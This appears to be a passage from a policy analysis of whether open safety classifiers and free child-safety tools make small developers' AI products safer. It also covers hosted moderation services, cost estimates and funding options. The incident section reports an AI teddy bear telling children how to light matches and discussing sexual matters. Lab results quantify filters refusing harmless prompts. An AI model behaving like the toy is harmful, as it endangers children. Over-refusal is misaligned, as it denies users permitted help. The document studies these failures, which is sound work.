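The best-documented small adopter is Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent over 700 million messages in two years. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo switched from building its own system to using Coop in a few days. Running Coop costs Kyodo $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives. In the first two weeks, Kyodo caught 19 child safety threats that ROOST says would otherwise have gone undetected.

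This shows that a small team can get Coop running, and that free software still has monthly costs. The 19 cases are harder to interpret because ROOST is describing its own product and doesn't define "threat", and nobody ran the old system alongside Coop to see what it would have caught. People use Kyodo to message each other, so its experience may not carry over to a company with a chatbot.

ROOST believes that many companies want to protect children but lack the tools. It points out that a few companies make the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST worries that stricter regulation without better tools would leave only established companies able to comply. But we would also expect low reporting if many companies preferred not to look for abuse, since looking creates work and the law doesn't require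 it. Free software solves the problem for companies that lack tools but changes little for those that would rather not look. We could start to tell the two kinds apart by checking how many small companies begin reporting now that Coop is available.

Some teams stall before installing anything because they don't know what to write in a policy. Techzine reports OpenAI's view that developers often struggle to turn safety goals into concrete rules and end up with inconsistent policies or filters that block too much. OpenAI therefore published the Teen Safety Policy Pack, ready-made prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and other models. The prompts cover topics such as violence, sexual content, harmful beauty ideals and dangerous challenges. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* adds that OpenAI wrote the policies with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group,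 and the consultancy everyone.ai.

A developer of a homework helper could start from these policies instead of writing rules from scratch, but would still need to test whether, for example, the rule on dangerous challenges blocks ordinary chemistry questions. OpenAI says the policies don't include everything it uses internally, and encourages developers to adapt them and combine them with other protections.

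### OpenAI's child-safety tools of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced practical resources for developers and a new image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The classifier can find abuse images that nobody has catalogued before, and it estimates whether an image is AI-generated. OpenAI offers it free through its API, so developers can't download the weights and OpenAI could withdraw it.

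Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool and finds roughly as many abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%, consistent with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image is about twice as likely to contain abuse. For a small team, the main benefit is having about half as many images to review.

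Early partners also reported results. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared, and the first two don't show how much abuse the classifier missed.

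Many of the smallest developers can't use OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* quotes an OpenAI official as saying that individual developers without specialist training won't get access. The restriction is reasonable because reviewing this material is legally sensitive and distressing. Coop provides free review and reporting software, but a startup still has to find and train a reviewer.

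CSAM classifiers are also harder to test than other classifiers. A startup can collect a few hundred tenants' messages to test Llama Guard, but it can't lawfully collect abuse images. It has to rely on tests by others, so the model card matters more than usual. ROOST says OpenAI's model card is the first for any CSAM classifier. The card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups, and notes that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. ROOST receives support from OpenAI, so its praise for the card isn't independent, but the listed weaknesses can help a team decide how far to trust the classifier.

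The guidance for developers covers rules for users, reporting channels, detection tools and ways to review what the tools flag. NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation and two other child-safety organisations contributed to it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

Developers who don't qualify for the classifier have other options. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends Image Intercept, an Internet Watch Foundation service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. It is available to eligible small businesses and startups and takes little technical skill to add. The guide also recommends Pathways, a free programme from an industry group called the Tech Coalition. Pathways gives small companies advice and lets eligible ones apply to use Microsoft's fingerprinting software. Fingerprints can't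 identify newly made images, so a startup with an image generator would still miss much of the abuse material its own product might create.

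## Are deployed systems safer than they would be without the open releases?

Small developers can sometimes get free protection without an open release, such as OpenAI's hosted classifier for abuse images. Open tools therefore make systems safer only to the extent that they add to such alternatives. No published study seems to have measured this added effect, so any estimate depends on assumptions about what developers would have done without the open tools.

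### What developers would have used instead

Every developer would still have the chat model's own refusals, strong or weak. A team could also have called a moderation API, relied on its cloud provider's filter, or written a prompt that asks a general model to check each message. Some teams would have done nothing, so it matters whether a provider's filter is on from the start. These were the terms of the main hosted services in November 2026:

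| Service | On without any setup? | Can it check a model the developer hosts? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry's guardrails | Yes, for models sold by Azure | No |
| The Gemini API's adjustable filters | No, for Gemini 2.5 and later | No |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No | Yes |

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is the closest free substitute for Llama Guard. It scores text against 13 fixed categories, and images against some of them. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, it is free for API users and doesn't count towards their monthly limits. Kivlichan writes in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the rate limits depend on a developer's usage tier. Developers can now get the scores in the same call that generates an answer. But OpenAI warns that the model still generates normally,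 so nothing is filtered unless the developer's code uses the scores to block answers.

Microsoft gives customers more protection by default. Its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm block content of medium severity or worse in both prompts and answers, according to Microsoft's table of thresholds. Customers can turn these filters off only with Microsoft's approval.

Google relies more on the model itself for safety. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters are off by default because of the newer models' "inherent safety". Developers can't switch off a separate layer, which covers severe harms such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. A startup that moved from Azure to Gemini could therefore lose its filter for harassment or hate speech without changing its own safety code.

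Teams that host their own models can pay for a filter such as Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which also works with self-hosted models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). In 2024, AWS set the price of content filtering at $0.15 per 1,000 text units, the blocks of text it bills for (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*). If each of the lease startup's 200,000 monthly checks used two units, the startup would pay $60 a month, not much more than the $48.40 for Llama Guard 3 on Cloudflare. At the European price of about €0.26 per 1,000 units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*), the same checks would cost about €103.

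Some of these substitutes themselves depend on an open release. Cloudflare sells a gateway that passes messages between an application and its model provider, and customers can switch on a filter in its settings. Liao explains in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that the filter runs on Llama Guard 3 8B. Counting this filter as something developers would have had anyway would understate the effect of Meta's release. Without Llama Guard, Cloudflare might have found another model, but perhaps later or at a higher price.

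Prompting an ordinary chat model to check messages is the only substitute for an open safety classifier that is nearly always available. In the NVIDIA researchers' tests, an ordinary chat model did somewhat worse than WildGuard on general harm but better on custom policies. A hospital that can't send patients' messages to another company could run this kind of check on its own machines.

OpenAI's free hosted Moderation API can also match the open classifiers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested chat models on 94 pieces of hateful text placed inside innocent tasks. Models protected by Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 or the Moderation API gave no harmful responses to the original texts. When the researchers wrapped the hateful text in other material, the Moderation API did best, with harmful responses below 5.3% for every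 model. They left out Google's Perspective API because it performed so badly. This is a small laboratory test of one kind of harm, but in a case like this an open classifier would add nothing for a team already using the Moderation API properly.

Without a published safety-training recipe, developers usually fine-tune without any safety data. But a team that knows this is a problem can have a language model write refusals for a few hundred prompts, as Bianchi and colleagues did. Published recipes save such a team some work, but their clearest additional effect is on developers who learn about the problem from them.

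### A simple estimate

We can estimate the additional effect of open classifiers with one multiplication:

gain = (share of harmful traffic in deployments protected only because of the release) × (share of remaining harm that the installed tool stops)

Suppose smaller developers' products would give 10,000 harmful answers a month if they relied only on the chat model's own refusals, and 2,000 of those would come from products that now use an open classifier. If an equally good substitute would have covered half of those 2,000 anyway, the open release matters only for the other 1,000. A classifier that stops 60% of those prevents 600 harmful answers a month, or 6% of the original 10,000.

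These numbers are assumptions, and the answer changes a great deal with them:

| Assumed situation | Harmful traffic covered by an open classifier | Share of it with no equal substitute | Remaining harm stopped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6% |
| Most adopters had a substitute | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Adopters carry little harmful traffic | 5% | 50% | 60% | 1.5% |
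| Both of these, and poor installation | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Hosts of open-weight models switch a classifier on for everyone | 50% | 80% | 60% | 24% |

The first input is a share of harmful traffic, which can be very different from the share of developers. If 200 of 1,000 small products install a classifier, 20% of developers have adopted one. But if those 200 are mostly lease chatbots and homework helpers, and together receive 5% of the harmful requests, the gain is 1.5%, as in the third row. Estimating the gain therefore requires data on which products receive the harmful requests, which even a perfect survey of developers wouldn't provide.

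Substitutes are rarely exactly as effective as the open tool. If the substitute in the starting example would have stopped 40% of the remaining harm instead of 60%, the gain would rise from 6% to 8%, because the open tool would also make products safer for the teams that would have used the substitute. If the substitute would have stopped 80%, the gain would fall to 4%, because those teams would be choosing a free tool over a better one, which makes their products less safe.

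The 6% is also a share of harmful answers, not of harmful requests. If the chat models refuse 90% of harmful requests, the 10,000 answers came from 100,000 requests, and the classifiers changed the outcome of 0.6% of them. Some of the people whose 600 answers were blocked will get the same content elsewhere. This is likely for a fraudster who can switch to an uncensored model in a minute, and much less likely for a teenager who asks a homework app about self-harm. The formula leaves out false alarms, which a team has to weigh separately.

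### The evidence nearest to cause and effect

A platform that switches on a filter for all its customers could provide the best evidence, because the filter would cover everyone, not just the careful customers who would choose it. Microsoft filters by default, and Cloudflare's customers can turn on checking for all the traffic through a gateway. Neither company seems to have published how many harmful answers users received before and after filtering was turned on. Liao gives one example, in which the gateway blocked a request for help stealing company data.

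The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a laboratory test. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how a filter changes a whole system's output. They sent 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, with and without Jev as the filter. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes.

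| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Jev blocks prompts that score 0.5 or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Jev blocks prompts at 0.9 and checks the answers to those between 0.3 and 0.9 | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The effect is very large, partly because the chat model refused so few prompts without the filter. A reply counted as "answered" if it contained no refusal phrase. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered answers and found that six were safe, so the share of prompts that led to a harmful answer was probably closer to 62% than 73%. The prompts came from public test sets, and most were blunt requests that Jev recognised easily. The paper doesn't describe Jev as an open model, though a developer could set up an open classifier in the same way.

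The experiment also shows that the benefit of a safety check depends on which safeguards are already in place. Blocking the highest-scoring prompts, without checking any answers, cut the share of harmful prompts answered to 6.5%. Checking answers as well lowered it only to 5.6% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 4.0%. Adding an open classifier would probably help about as little for a startup whose provider already filters its messages.

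Incident reports could in principle show what happens without a filter. The best-documented case at a small developer involves Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that the consumer group PIRG found that the toy explained how to find and light matches and discussed sexual matters at length. OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its policies. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, treats the case as direct harm to children, although the conversations PIRG described were with its own researchers.

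None of these accounts establishes whether a separate classifier was checking the bear's answers. Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare* reports FoloToy's claim that it has since added safeguards and "upgraded filters", which might mean that it had filters before. No independent retest of the toy seems to exist, and a retest couldn't show whether the filters caused any improvement, because the model changed too. The bear had used GPT-4o by default, and Futurism found that customers could choose GPT-5.1 after the relaunch.

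The lack of an open classifier probably didn't cause this incident. FoloToy used OpenAI's models, so it could have called OpenAI's moderation endpoint for free. That endpoint might have flagged the sexual content, but instructions for lighting a match are harmless for most adults and don't obviously fit any of its categories. *YouthSafe* (2025) argues that general safety classifiers miss the subtler risks in conversations between young people and AI systems. A toymaker needs a policy written for children, which is a better reason than price to use a tool such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

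The exposed Ollama servers are no better as evidence about filters. A second entry in the same database, OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, describes hackers using them for scams and phishing. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, and SentinelLABS, which did the research, mostly describes what attackers could do with such servers.

The closure of Perspective API will create a natural experiment, though it concerns forums more than chatbots. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Some small operators depend on Perspective. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one user says it is their community's only tool against toxic posts, and another suggests switching to a general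 language model. Researchers could compare toxic posts on such forums in the months before and after the closure. If little changed, that would suggest that small operators quickly find substitutes when a free tool disappears.

### Developers with no good substitute

The case that open releases improve safety is strongest for developers who host their own models, especially those who do so because they can't send users' messages to another company. Those who can't share messages can't use OpenAI's endpoint or Amazon's filter, since both require sending the text out. VIPS's unsigned comparison page, *Llama Guard 3 vs OpenAI Moderation*, similarly recommends starting with the free API and choosing Llama Guard when data has to stay in-house or the product needs its own categories.

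Without the open releases, these developers could still write their own prompt for a general model, as the hospital in the earlier example could. The releases therefore help them only as much as a purpose-built classifier improves on a prompted general model. That improvement may be small on test scores but larger in practice, because a small classifier is cheap enough to run on every message and a large chat model may not be. A tiny school project, for example, might be able to afford only the classifier.

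Open tools also give developers more control over when their classifier changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that developers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate their settings. A team that keeps its own copy of Llama Guard will get the same score for the same message next year, although the copy will also keep its old mistakes. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a complaint to Microsoft, a customer said that messages the hosted filter used to block had begun to pass, although nobody at the customer's company had changed the settings. But the first example is a Korean sentence meaning roughly "Is there any recent IT news?", so Microsoft may have fixed a false alarm.

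### Shared testing and research

The estimate leaves out people who never install a classifier but benefit from research that uses one. Liao mentions that MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses Llama Guard to evaluate chat models. If a large company fixes its model because of such a test, everyone who builds on that model benefits.

Researchers can do this with a hosted service, but they depend on its owner. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines what the closure of Perspective API means for research that used it for measurement. After December, nobody will be able to rerun those measurements with the original tool. A service's owner can also withhold information. François and colleagues note that Azure's API didn't give developers the probability scores needed to calculate average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier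 ranks harmful content above harmless content.

This is a good argument for having some open classifiers, but a weaker one for having many. Research groups need a stable classifier that everyone can download, and they already have several. Wide use of one classifier is also risky, because developers may train their models to satisfy its particular definition of harm. Better measurements make a product safer only if someone acts on them.

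### Careful teams and harmful traffic

Teams that care about safety are more likely to look for a classifier, and they probably also write better system prompts, choose safer models and test more. If we compared their products with those of other teams, we would credit the classifier with the effects of these other choices too. People who want a model without limits can use systems that have no classifier. According to LexisNexis, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described the use of exposed open models as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". A free classifier doesn't prevent the criminal use when the criminals run the servers themselves.

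But selection can also increase the gain. A company that runs an AI companion or a mental-health chatbot has more reason to install a filter than a lease startup does, because its users mention suicide more often. If such companies adopt first, 5% of developers might handle 20% of the harmful traffic, and the gain would be back at 6%. Nobody has published the traffic data needed to settle this. Adopters probably handle less than their share of deliberate misuse and more than their share of accidental harm to vulnerable users, so the answer may depend on which of these a funder or regulator cares about.

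### Filters that don't filter

An installed classifier can leave a product less safe if it doesn't work and the team is less careful because of it. Klymok (2025), a developer using Microsoft's service, reported that he tried to trigger every category of a content filter he had set up, and the agent answered normally each time. This is one person's experience, but others could easily have the same problem under Microsoft's rules. If a developer gives an agent its own guardrail, it completely replaces the one on the underlying model. A strict setting on the model then has no effect, and the agent's calls to outside tools may go unchecked.

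Microsoft's labels could also lead a developer who wants a stricter filter to choose a weaker one. In its table of severity levels, Microsoft describes "High" as the "most restrictive" setting, but "High" flags only the most severe content and so lets the most through.

These examples come from hosted filters, but open classifiers can be installed badly in similar ways, such as with software that approves any reply containing the word "safe". False assurance is therefore a reason to install any filter carefully. It reduces the added safety from open classifiers only if they fail more often than the alternatives, which they might, since the developer has to write more of the code.

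A broken filter is worse than no filter only if it leads the team to skip another safeguard, such as reading users' complaints or choosing a safer chat model. That is plausible, but there seems to be no study of whether small teams do it. Routine test messages would have revealed both of Microsoft's problems.

### What a funder should pay for

Suppose a foundation wants to reduce harm from small developers' products and can fund only one project. It can roughly compare its options using the starting example. Each row below is a separate calculation with invented numbers, and the last column shows the improvement over today.

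| Project | Assumed result | Extra harmful answers stopped, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Another general classifier | Everyone with an open classifier switches to one that stops 66% of the remaining harm instead of 60% | 120 |
| Integration | Hosts switch on a classifier for products with another 10% of harmful traffic, half of which had no filter | 300 |
| Languages | A quarter of the harmful answers in adopters' products are in languages where the tool stops 20%, and this rises to 60% | 200 |
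| Upkeep | A quarter of the installed classifiers have stopped working, and someone repairs them | 300 |

The new classifier does worst because its users already have something nearly as good. To match integration at 300, it would have to stop 75% of the remaining harm. Integration's weakness is that a host must agree to pay for the extra computing and accept complaints about false alarms. A funder should get that agreement before paying for any software.

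The funder needs measurement to know which row is closest to the truth, though measurement doesn't itself block harmful answers. On present evidence, the gain from all the open classifiers together could plausibly be 0.3% or 24%. The funder could start cheaply by testing whole products. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a method that treats the application as a black box, sends it adversarial prompts and counts the answers that break the application's rules. Running the same prompts with the classifier on and off would show how much it adds to the product's other protections, but not how often real users send such prompts.

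For a better study, a host with 1,000 small customers could switch on the classifier for a random half of them first and for the rest two months later. Choosing the first half at random would deal with selective adoption. Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from would read a random sample from both. If 1% of answers were harmful without the classifier and 0.4% with it, about 3,000 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At 20 seconds each, reading them would take about 33 hours and cost roughly $1,300 at $40 an hour. The host should plan for several times as many answers, because those from the same product tend to be similar. It would also need users' permission for strangers to read their conversations. Even so, the study would cost far less than training a new classifier.

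The host should also record which customers already had a filter. Without that record, the study would show whether the classifier works but not whether the customers needed it. Incident databases could also help if they recorded whether a filter was running, which version it was and whether it flagged the harmful answer.

Another release is still the right choice when no existing tool meets the need, which may be the case for audio. OpenAI's moderation endpoint doesn't classify audio, and Microsoft's guardrail system excludes audio models such as Whisper, so a small company that makes a talking toy has to turn speech into text before checking it. A funder considering a speech classifier should set aside part of the grant for maintaining it and, before training begins, find a toymaker willing to install it.
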